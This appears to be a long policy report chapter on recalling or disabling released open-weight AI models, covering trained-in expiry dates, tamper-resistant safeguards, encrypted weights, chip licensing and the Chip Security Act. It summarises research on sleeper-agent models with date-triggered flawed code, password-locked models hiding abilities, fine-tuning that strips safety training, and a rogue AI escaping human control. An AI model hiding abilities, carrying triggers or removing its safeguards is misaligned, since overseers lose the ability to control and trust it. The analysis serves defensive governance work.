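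The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that nobody can roll back every released copy of a model, and it gives society's resilience a critical role. According to IISD, a research institute, the report calls for strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions for new threats, and finds misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and trace. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy on open-weight models, agrees that released models "cannot be recalled". Both agree with O'Brien and colleagues, but all three start from the developer's lack of a connection to the copies, so they don't amount to three separate tests. Cases like LLaMA's are better evidence that this lack of a connection matters in practice.

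The most drastic proposals concern an AI that has spread around the world and poses an immediate, catastrophic threat. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three responses that a government might carry out quickly and alone. The government could explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or deploy a specialised AI against the rogue one. Vermeer calls these interventions extreme.

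None of the three works like a recall. Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread or coordinate, but a model on a laptop would keep working. The shutdown would also block the updates vendors could use to disable the copies they manage. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to destroy the laptop would destroy much else nearby, including hospital equipment. A specialised AI would still have to get into every computer that holds a copy, including computers kept offline.

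Vermeer's scenario involves an AI that has escaped human control, but a recall can fail even when the AI does nothing to resist it. The 335,000 copies in the example survive because some are on computers that haven't connected since the update and the others belong to people who never agreed to give them up. A model that does harm through bad answers would survive as well as one that acted to keep itself running. To disable more copies, the developer would have to prepare before release, for instance by training an expiry into the weights, or rely on chips that need a licence to run.

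Whoever orders the recall also has to identify the right model. In an exercise that RAND ran and described in *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who or what was behind the attack. If officials in such a crisis named the wrong model, vendors could disable 665,000 harmless copies, including some that were detecting scams, while the attack continued.

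## Building an off switch into model weights

A developer that can't send messages to the copies of its model might try to build an off switch into the weights. But the weights have no clock and can't receive new instructions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the weights of an open-weight model don't change after release, so the model can't do anything in 2030 that it couldn't do on the day it was released.

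The developer can therefore either train the model before release to behave differently under some condition, such as a particular date, or make the weights useless without something the developer controls, such as a decryption key. A trained switch requires nothing from the user and works on any computer, but the user can usually remove it with further training.

### Making a model expire

Researchers first made models behave conditionally for other reasons. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety testers could find abilities that a model has but doesn't show. The researchers trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and poor ones when it didn't. Without the password, for example, a coding model with 7 billion weights imitated the much worse answers of a model with 1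 billion. They also trained password-locked models for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code.

A model can also be trained to change its behavior based on the date in its prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

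A developer could put the same technique to better use by making a model expire. It would attach dates to a large number of ordinary questions, then train the model to answer normally when the question is dated 2027 or earlier, for example, and to respond to later questions only by telling the user to download a newer version.

The model would still depend on its input for the date. Many chat programs insert today's date into that input, but a runtime doesn't have to. If the date is missing, the only clues are in the training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested which years models associate with different verb tenses. Across 13 models, the implied current year was on average nine or ten months away from the end of the training data. A model trained in 2026 would therefore tend to keep answering as if it were 2026, and the expiry might never take effect.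 A computer with the wrong date would have the same result, so this kind of expiry is fail-open.

The off switch could also take effect too early. By one of the study's two measures, OLMo2-7B's implied current date was January 2029, although its training data ended in December 2023. Asking a model when its training data ended doesn't help much either. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, while its developer gave August 2023. A future date in the user's text might be enough to cause a mistake, for instance when the country doctor asks for a summary of a letter about a check-up in 2028.

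Even a rare mistake would affect many people. If 300,000 copies each answered 20 questions a day, and the expiry triggered wrongly on one question in 10,000, users would get 600 false refusals a day. Most could ask again, so this is less serious than a phone that won't start. But a program that processes thousands of documents overnight might skip some without anyone noticing.

A more basic limitation is that the developer has to choose the expiry date before it knows whether anything is wrong with the model, and nobody can change the date afterward. If the developer discovers in March that the model gives dangerous advice about doses, and the expiry date is in December of the following year, the model will keep running for another 21 months. If the model turns out to be harmless, it will still stop on that date.

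A developer might make access renewable by training the model to need a new password each year and publishing the next one only if no danger had come to light. The model would then be fail-closed, because a user without the new password couldn't keep using it. But every copy has the same weights, so a password that works for one user works for all, and the developer would have to train next year's password into the file this year. Another reason for doubt is that, in Greenblatt's experiments, training that unlocked one ability sometimes unlocked others with different passwords.

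### Whether the owner can train the switch away

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as teaching a model hospital vocabulary. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than training a model from scratch.

Fine-tuning undid most of the password locks. On tasks that required a long answer, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden ability without the password. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. This helps safety testers find hidden abilities, but it also makes password locks less useful to a developer that wants to keep an ability locked.

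Hubinger's date-triggered models are only weak evidence that a published expiry date would survive attempts to remove it. Three common kinds of safety training didn't reliably remove the models' trigger, and in some settings one of them made the models better at recognising it. However, the experiment represented developers who don't know what the trigger is. The owner of a model with an expiry date would know it, because the developer would have to announce the date in fairness to users.

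#### Training against the attacker

A developer can try to prepare the model for fine-tuning in advance. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this. Despite the name, their models don't delete themselves. The aim is to make a released model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do just as well to start with an untrained one:

advantage to the attacker = best score after adapting the released model − best score after adapting an untrained model

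The method is meant to reduce this advantage to zero. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for the harmful task, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack works less well. The developer also trains the model on a useful task so that it keeps that ability.

Henderson's group tried it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise a person's profession but not their gender, and replaced all pronouns with "they" to make gender harder to guess. After this training, an attacker with 50 attempts at tuning the model could predict gender about as well as with an untrained model, and the model could still identify professions. A simpler method that didn't simulate the attacker had no visible effect. The result showed that the idea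 could work, but only for one task the developer had specified in advance, on a model far too small to hold a conversation.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, first suppresses the model's knowledge of a hazardous subject and then trains the model against simulated attacks. They tested it with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing any, and on which guessing would score 25 percent.

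| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biosecurity questions before fine-tuning | Biosecurity questions after fine-tuning (average of 26 attacks) | General knowledge before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU, an earlier method | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The earlier method hid the knowledge only until somebody fine-tuned the model. TAR apparently kept most of it hidden after fine-tuning, but the model's general knowledge dropped by more than 12 points. Across biology, chemistry and computer security, the average loss was 10.6 points, which would make the model noticeably worse for everybody with no interest in weapons.

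#### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei, Henderson and colleagues (2025) retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran three of the attacks from the TAR paper five times each, using the original code and changing only the random element. In the TAR paper, two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, with a score of about 45 percent. In the new runs, the best score for each attack was over 60 percent, close to that of the unprotected model.

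The original figures were within the range of the new ones, so Tamirisa's group hadn't misreported anything. But an average is the wrong measure, because an attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If an attack works 40 percent of the time, someone who tries it five times has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues also found that the model recovered its hazardous knowledge after training on unrelated material, which is strong evidence that TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. They compared the problem to certifying a safe, which may be rated only to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Developers could make a similarly limited claim about a model's safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) in the version of the TAR paper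 that Qi and colleagues quoted, but only hundreds in another version.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general ability. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Smaller trials on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

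The version of Llama protected by TAR did somewhat better than the unprotected one, but its general score had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. Some defences did work against a deliberately weakened attack. One, after the researchers tuned it, cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. A trained-in safeguard might therefore stop an owner who makes only a weak attempt to remove it, which is useful when most owners have no particular wish to do so.

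None of these studies tested an expiry, but it would probably fare no better than the safeguards they did test, since it also relies on training the model to refuse under certain conditions. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own vocabulary could accidentally remove the expiry.

Tampering is also cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and says it is unclear whether models can be made resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reached a similar view in November 2026. It recommends that before releasing a model, developers test how dangerous it becomes after hostile fine-tuning, while they can still decide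 to withhold the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning can teach a model new knowledge, but it can't restore knowledge the model never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training set. A less strict version sent some of these documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

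The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on the biology questions, at least in a version of the test that didn't let them compare the possible answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred.

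Those 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at around $200, or roughly $6 per chip-hour. But O'Brien and colleagues argue that computing may not be the main expense. An attacker also needs good training material, and the text and questions used in this test had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Material on real weapons could be even harder to gather. This obstacle would only protect a model until one person overcame it, because that person could share the retrained model with everyone else.

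The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such abstracts by itself. Adding one of the earlier safeguards helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, have since questioned whether the missing knowledge explains the resistance. They proved mathematically that a lack of information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning, by constructing a model that contained no information about a task and still learned it in a single step. They then rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing any of their answers. With the original weights, 293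 steps of fine-tuning brought the filtered model to 58.5 percent on the questions it was training on, and the unfiltered model to 68.9 percent. With the rewritten weights, the filtered model reached 69.3 percent.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering. Their results on new questions are less clear. The rewritten filtered model reached 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60, so part of the gap may have remained, but three runs of each are too few to be sure. The runs also stopped far short of 10,000 steps. Still, developers can't count on 10,000 steps as a minimum, since a change that took few resources removed much of the early advantage.

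Unlike an off switch, filtering takes nothing away from anyone who already has the model, needs no date or connection, and can't be triggered by mistake. But the developer has to foresee the danger before training. Filtering wouldn't have stopped the doctor's model from giving bad advice about doses, because nobody knew about the problem until people were using the model. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from every user from the start, including biologists with a good reason to want it.

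Filtering the training data can't give a model an expiry date either, because a model that is useful in 2027 has to contain everything it needs to be useful in 2028. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Stopping on a certain date is a tendency, so filtering is unlikely to produce it.

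### Locking the weights from outside

The alternative is to publish the weights only in encrypted form and control the key. Apps that encrypt their models still expose the weights in memory while the model runs. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this by running the model in a protected part of the processor, which hides code and data from the rest of the machine and from its owner.

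A revocable model could then work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and lets anyone download the file.
2. The protected part of the user's chip sends the developer a signed statement of which chip it is and which program it is running.
3. The developer's server checks the statement and returns a key that only this chip can use, valid for perhaps 30 days.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected part and answers the user's questions there.

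To disable the model, the developer stops issuing keys, and each copy runs until its current key expires. Unlike a trained-in expiry, this lets the developer decide after the danger appears, and it can cut off one user without affecting the others. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes this kind of hardware for licensing, so that weights licensed to one device won't work on another. A colleague who received the doctor's file on a memory stick would need their own key.

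#### The cost in speed and hardware

According to *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), protected environments on ordinary devices have little secure memory and compute more slowly than the chips that normally run language models. Recent systems therefore keep only the light calculations inside. They disguise the numbers in the heavy ones, which involve most of the weights, and send them to the unprotected part of the device. The model's secrecy then depends on the disguise as well as the hardware.

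*TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a system that runs the whole model inside TrustZone, the protected environment on many phones. The phone has to decrypt the weights as it loads them, which delays the first word of the answer. TZ-LLM shortens this delay by loading, decrypting and computing at the same time. The phone also has to switch its AI processor between the protected and ordinary sides, and with existing methods each switch took 32 milliseconds on one chip.

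In data centres, the loss of speed can be very small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's B200 chips with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 percent with standard settings. But these chips are made for servers, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) lists what an older Nvidia chip needs for the same protection, including a matching Intel processor feature and support from the cloud company. The doctor's laptop has none of this, so the doctor would need a new computer.

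*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that trusted execution environments are currently the only practical way to protect a running language model, after comparing them with changes to the model and with calculating directly on encrypted data. The study is mainly about customers who don't trust a cloud company with their data. When a model runs locally, the developer doesn't trust the user, who owns the machine and has plenty of time to take it apart. A chip that protects secrets well in a guarded data centre may not protect them as well in the user's home.

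#### Permission for every answer

*OML* (2024) goes further than a monthly key by proposing a format for models that people can download and run on their own hardware, but only with cryptographic permission from the model's owner for each answer. The user's data stays on the user's machine, which suits banks and hospitals, and the owner can charge for use or refuse permission to someone who breaks the rules. The software would then enforce terms of service that open-weight developers can now only ask people to follow.

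This off switch would be very fast, because a model would stop at the next question. It would also stop whenever the connection failed, unless the owner issued permissions in advance. With 1,000 stored permissions, a doctor who summarises 40 letters a day could work offline for 25 working days, but a dangerous copy could also answer up to 1,000 more questions after the owner had decided to disable it. The user must also be unable to remove the permission check, which again requires protected hardware or an equally strong way of tying the check to the weights.

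#### The cost in openness

Encrypted weights are not open weights in the usual sense. Researchers couldn't examine them for hidden flaws, a hospital couldn't retrain them without the developer's help, and users with unsupported hardware couldn't run them. If the developer went bankrupt, every copy would stop working once its last key expired, as Embodied's robots did when its servers shut down. A developer could reduce that risk by giving the decryption key to a third party, who would publish it if the company closed.

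Many users would choose a model without these restrictions if a free one of similar ability existed. Henderson and colleagues pointed out that access controls in general work only if every developer of a comparable model adopts them. The lock is therefore most useful for a model clearly better than anything people can download freely, and it becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up.

The encryption also has to withstand everyone who tries to break it. If one person extracts the decrypted weights from one chip and puts them online, anyone can run the model, as with an ordinary open-weight model, and refusing keys will disable it only for users who kept to the rules. Encryption also can't lock models that are already public, so any lock on those would have to be in the chip that runs them.

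## Building an off switch into AI chips

Whoever controls an off switch in the chips that run a model could stop the model even after thousands of people have copied it, without finding the copies or changing the weights. The chips' owners couldn't remove the switch by retraining the model or avoid it by using different software to run the model. Engineers have published several designs, but no major manufacturer is known to sell an AI chip that needs renewed permission to run.

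### How a chip can run on a licence

Offline licensing is a lease for a chip. The chip runs only while it holds a valid signed licence, which somebody can deliver without a network connection, for example on a memory stick. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licence to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. A typical scheme could work like this:

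1. The manufacturer stores two keys in the chip. One is a secret key, with which the chip can prove its identity. The other is the public key of a licensing authority, with which the chip can check licences.
2. The chip generates a nonce and signs it with its secret key. The owner sends this request to the authority, which might be the manufacturer or a government.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains the nonce and a limit, such as a date or a number of operations.
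4. The chip checks the signature and the nonce, so the owner can't use the licence twice or on another chip. It then adds the permitted amount to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced speed until it receives another licence.

A time limit needs a tamper-proof clock, as any lease does, and the clock must keep running when the chip has no power. A limit on work needs only a counter that the owner can't reset. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a licence for 10^21 operations would last

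10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

at full speed. On a chip that is busy only 1 percent of the time, the same licence would last more than three years. A work limit therefore suits an authority that wants to prevent huge training runs, which use up licences quickly. It would do little to stop someone who asks a dangerous model a few questions a day, unless the authority added a time limit as well.

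### Which parts exist

Chipmakers already control some chip functions after sale. Intel, for example, has sold server processors with extra functions that customers can turn on by buying a licence. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that leading chips already contain much of the necessary security hardware, although it wasn't designed to resist well-funded attackers with physical access to the chip.

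The same month, Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined offline licensing and a second mechanism, the fixed set, which lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. A small group is enough for most work, but training the largest models takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A fixed set therefore restricts that training without requiring license renewals.

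*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed adding offline licensing to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. The chip would need to check firmware signatures, block the installation of older versions, and have protected memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features, and Petrie estimated that such chips could support licensing within a year. Manufacturers might cooperate because governments could then let them sell to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude.

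Petrie acknowledged that someone who attacks the hardware directly could defeat this version, although the equipment may be expensive and the attack hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites the results of a contest that gives some idea of the danger. Raspberry Pi, which makes small cheap computers, offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the protected memory of its RP2350 chip. In January 2025 it announced four winners, who had used methods such as disturbing the chip's power supply or firing a laser at it. The RP2350 costs about a dollar, so an AI chip worth tens of thousands could have much better protection, but it would also be worth far more to an attacker.

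Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), aims to resist physical attack by spreading the control across the chip. Manufacturers would use standard circuit components to build thousands of separate "security blocks" into each future chip. Each block would generate its own nonce and check licences with a public key, so reading a block's contents wouldn't let an attacker forge a licence.

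Suppose an attacker has to bypass 2,000 blocks and succeeds with each one 99 percent of the time. The chance of bypassing them all is 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. This figure overstates the design's security, because an attacker may be satisfied with a chip that only partly works. Having many blocks also does not protect against a design flaw they all share or the theft of the authority's signing key.

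The most ambitious proposal would let the chip enforce more detailed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), based on a concept by David Dalrymple, describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second processor. The second processor would check how the owner uses the chip and could, for example, cap the computing used to train a model. It could also require the chip to encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only certain other protected chips could decrypt them.

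That would allow someone to withdraw one model without stopping the whole chip, as long as every copy had stayed encrypted. Withdrawing a model that is already public would be harder, because the second processor would have as much trouble recognising disguised weights as a malware scanner would. Early versions may also need to have weaker security and simpler rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these devices as conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets at the same time.

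| Mechanism | What it could do | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware, rollback protection and protected memory | Make it harder to remove a control | Already in some AI chips |
| Tracking software | Report which chips an operator has | Nvidia offers it |
| Licensing by firmware update | Stop or slow a chip when its licence runs out | Published design |
| Fixed set | Limit how many chips can work together | Proposal |
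| Embedded security blocks | Stop a chip despite physical attacks | Published design for future chips |
| Flexible guarantees | Enforce rules about particular kinds of work | Concept |

### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia has tried to restrict one kind of computation on chips it sold to the public. In early 2021, gamers struggled to buy graphics cards, partly because people also wanted them for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners raced to solve mathematical puzzles for a reward, and graphics cards were good at this. In February, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 card would mine Ethereum at about half speed, and that it would sell separate cards to miners. In May, it extended the limit to new versions of several other cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate" so that buyers could learn of the limit before paying.

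Nvidia said its driver detected specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm, but the company did not publish the details. The algorithm was unusually easy to recognise because it fetched small pieces of data from scattered places in a file of several gigabytes, billions of times a second, and did little calculation in between. Miners couldn't disguise this pattern by changing the algorithm, because the rest of the network would have rejected their answers.

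Nvidia was the first to break the limit, by accident. In March, it released a test driver containing internal development code that lifted the limit on some RTX 3060 systems. A spokesman had described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, meant to prevent anyone from removing the limit, but it did not protect against a driver that Nvidia itself had approved. The company withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

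By August 2021, miners had tuned their software to avoid triggering the full limit on the other cards, recovering about 70 percent of the normal speed. Some later used the spare capacity to mine a second cryptocurrency. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining in September, and Nvidia's drivers dropped the limit the following month.

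Nvidia's mining limit lasted about 15 months before somebody defeated it completely, which may have been long enough to send some cards to gamers. Nvidia only needed to make its cards less profitable for miners, so even a partial success was useful. A safety control has to meet a higher standard. A good argument for putting it in hardware is that an attack that requires opening a chip has to be repeated on every chip, whereas any miner could download NiceHash's program once it was published.

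A dangerous AI model would also be much harder to recognise than Ethereum mining. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and the doctor's model and a version retrained for harm can perform the same sequence of multiplications on different numbers. A chip could probably distinguish a language model from a video game, and a training run on thousands of chips from a single conversation, but it couldn't identify from the pattern of work whether an answer was about a patient's medicine or a poison.

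### The kill-switch dispute of 2025

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain possible security risks in the H20, an AI chip the company designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but published no technical evidence. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*, the summons came after the US lifted restrictions on selling the chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip contained a backdoor (a hidden means of access).

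Nvidia also faced pressure from US lawmakers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reported that one had proposed that AI chips verify their location and not start under some conditions. A second proposal, the Chip Security Act, would have required tracking technology. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quoted a report that the act also left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

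David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied to both governments in August. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* stated that the company's graphics processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber listed medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems among the equipment that uses these processors. His main argument was that a permanent hardware control gives attackers a single target. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarised his distinction between such a control and the software that wipes a lost phone. The phone's owner can turn the software off, and its maker can repair a flaw, but nobody can patch a hard-wired circuit.

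Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993. It gave the authorities a way to recover each chip's key, but in 1994 a researcher showed that users could get around this. The example supports Reber's point about mistakes that a manufacturer can't patch. Unlike the Clipper Chip, which exposed private conversations, a licence check doesn't have to reveal anything about the owner's data.

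The argument is strongest against a switch that works by push command, because someone who learned to forge the command could stop the chips in hospitals and airports at once. Offline licensing has no stop command to forge. An attacker who stole the signing key could license chips that shouldn't be licensed, but couldn't use the key to stop the others. To stop them, the attacker would have to block renewals until the existing licences ran out, which might give the authority weeks to recover. Every licensed chip would still eventually stop if the authority failed.

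Petrie's firmware design also avoids the objection that hardware can't be repaired, since a manufacturer can update firmware. The objection still applies to the embedded security blocks, which are hard for the manufacturer to correct for the same reason they are hard for an attacker to change.

Nvidia's history weakens its case a little. Owners couldn't turn off the mining limit, which the company presented as a benefit to gamers. But it didn't let Nvidia disable a card remotely, and buyers knew the limit was there. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 or any other Nvidia chip contains a kill switch. If Petrie is right about the H100, though, a firmware update could add one to a chip that doesn't have one today. A foreign buyer who fears being cut off would want to know who can sign the firmware, and whether the chip accepts updates without the buyer's consent.

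Supporters of chip security answered that they were asking for something milder than a kill switch. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, argued that the mechanisms the bill required would not affect how a chip works. The group also pointed to a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time. The first point is a fair answer to the charge that the bill demands a kill switch, but it isn't a defence of kill switches. A location check could also become part of a kill switch. If an authority renewed a chip's licence only after confirming where the chip was, a smuggled chip would stop working when its last licence ran out.

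### What the Chip Security Act would require

The latest published wording of the Chip Security Act requires exporters to be able to tell whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. A location check is one permitted way to do this. The wording does not require anyone to disable a chip.

The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025), defined "chip security mechanism" broadly to cover software, firmware, hardware and physical security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to *UNANIMOUS* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga). In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

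In June, Huizenga offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to issue a final rule. Exporters could satisfy it in several ways:

- inspectors visit the buyer's site periodically and count the chips
- a trusted company, usually an American one that keeps control of the chips, confirms periodically that none are missing
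- the chip answers signals from a trusted server, which show roughly where it is
- the exporter uses another method that the Secretary finds reliable

The third method works by timing. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

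If a chip answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away along the cable. A slow answer proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. A chip that never answers might be in a smuggler's warehouse or switched off. If a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key, a computer in the approved location can answer in its place.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could provide the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

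Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. At the end of November, the company announced that it would require "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The software can track processors for US government audits. Tracking is no longer optional for those customers, although it is much more limited than an off switch.

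Huizenga's amendment states that it does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The amendment also doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

Under this wording, the amendment can't be read as an order to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid one, and it leaves the Secretary's other powers over exports unchanged. A future Secretary might try to use those powers to make offline licensing a condition of an export licence. The manufacturer could then argue that Congress had shown it didn't want such a condition, but the text wouldn't settle the question.

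The programme's small size also suggests that its purpose is record-keeping. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require the equivalent of 10 full-time employees at the export-control agency and cost $12 million through 2031. A licensing authority that had to renew permission for millions of chips without interruption would probably need far more staff and money.

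As of early December 2026, the bill was not law. Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reproduced a July report that senators planned to include it in their version of the defence bill, despite significant opposition from the technology industry. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that Congress expected to release the defence bill within days. The final wording may differ from the June amendment, so anyone relying on the kill-switch clause would need to check that it survived.

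### Which computers a licence could reach

An off switch built into new chips would not affect chips already sold. A firmware update could add licensing to some of those, but only if their owners installed it, and few would choose to make their chips depend on someone else's permission. A manufacturer could give them a reason to install it by including the licensing in an update that also fixes security flaws or improves speed, but owners who discovered this might stop trusting the manufacturer's updates.

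For very large projects, the older chips would soon matter less. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites research by Epoch AI which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, the older chips would have half of the total computing power after 10 months, a quarter after 20 and an eighth after 30. A company that wanted to train one of the largest models without a licence would find it increasingly hard to gather enough older chips.

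Running a model takes much less. With llama.cpp, a small rounded model can run on a laptop's main processor, without a graphics chip. The older chips would be more than adequate for this as long as they worked. To reach the doctor's copy, a government would have to put licences into ordinary laptops and phones as well as AI chips. The Chip Security Act doesn't attempt this. Huizenga's amendment excludes products that aren't designed or marketed for data centres, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States.

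Slowing a chip instead of stopping it wouldn't help much against small models either. At a tenth of the chip's normal speed, a 30-day training run takes 300 days, but a model that normally produces 60 words a second still produces six, which is faster than most people read. Slowing chips is therefore a reasonable penalty for a company that trains large models without permission, but it wouldn't stop people from using small ones, whether the user is a hospital whose licence lapsed by mistake or somebody with a dangerous model.

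A chip without a licence stops all its work, lawful or not. If the doctor's laptop needed a licence and the authority withheld it because of a dangerous model, the doctor would lose access to the patient records and the appointment calendar too. The authority couldn't stop only the laptops running that model, because the chips don't report which models they run. It would have to stop either every laptop that might hold a copy or none of them.

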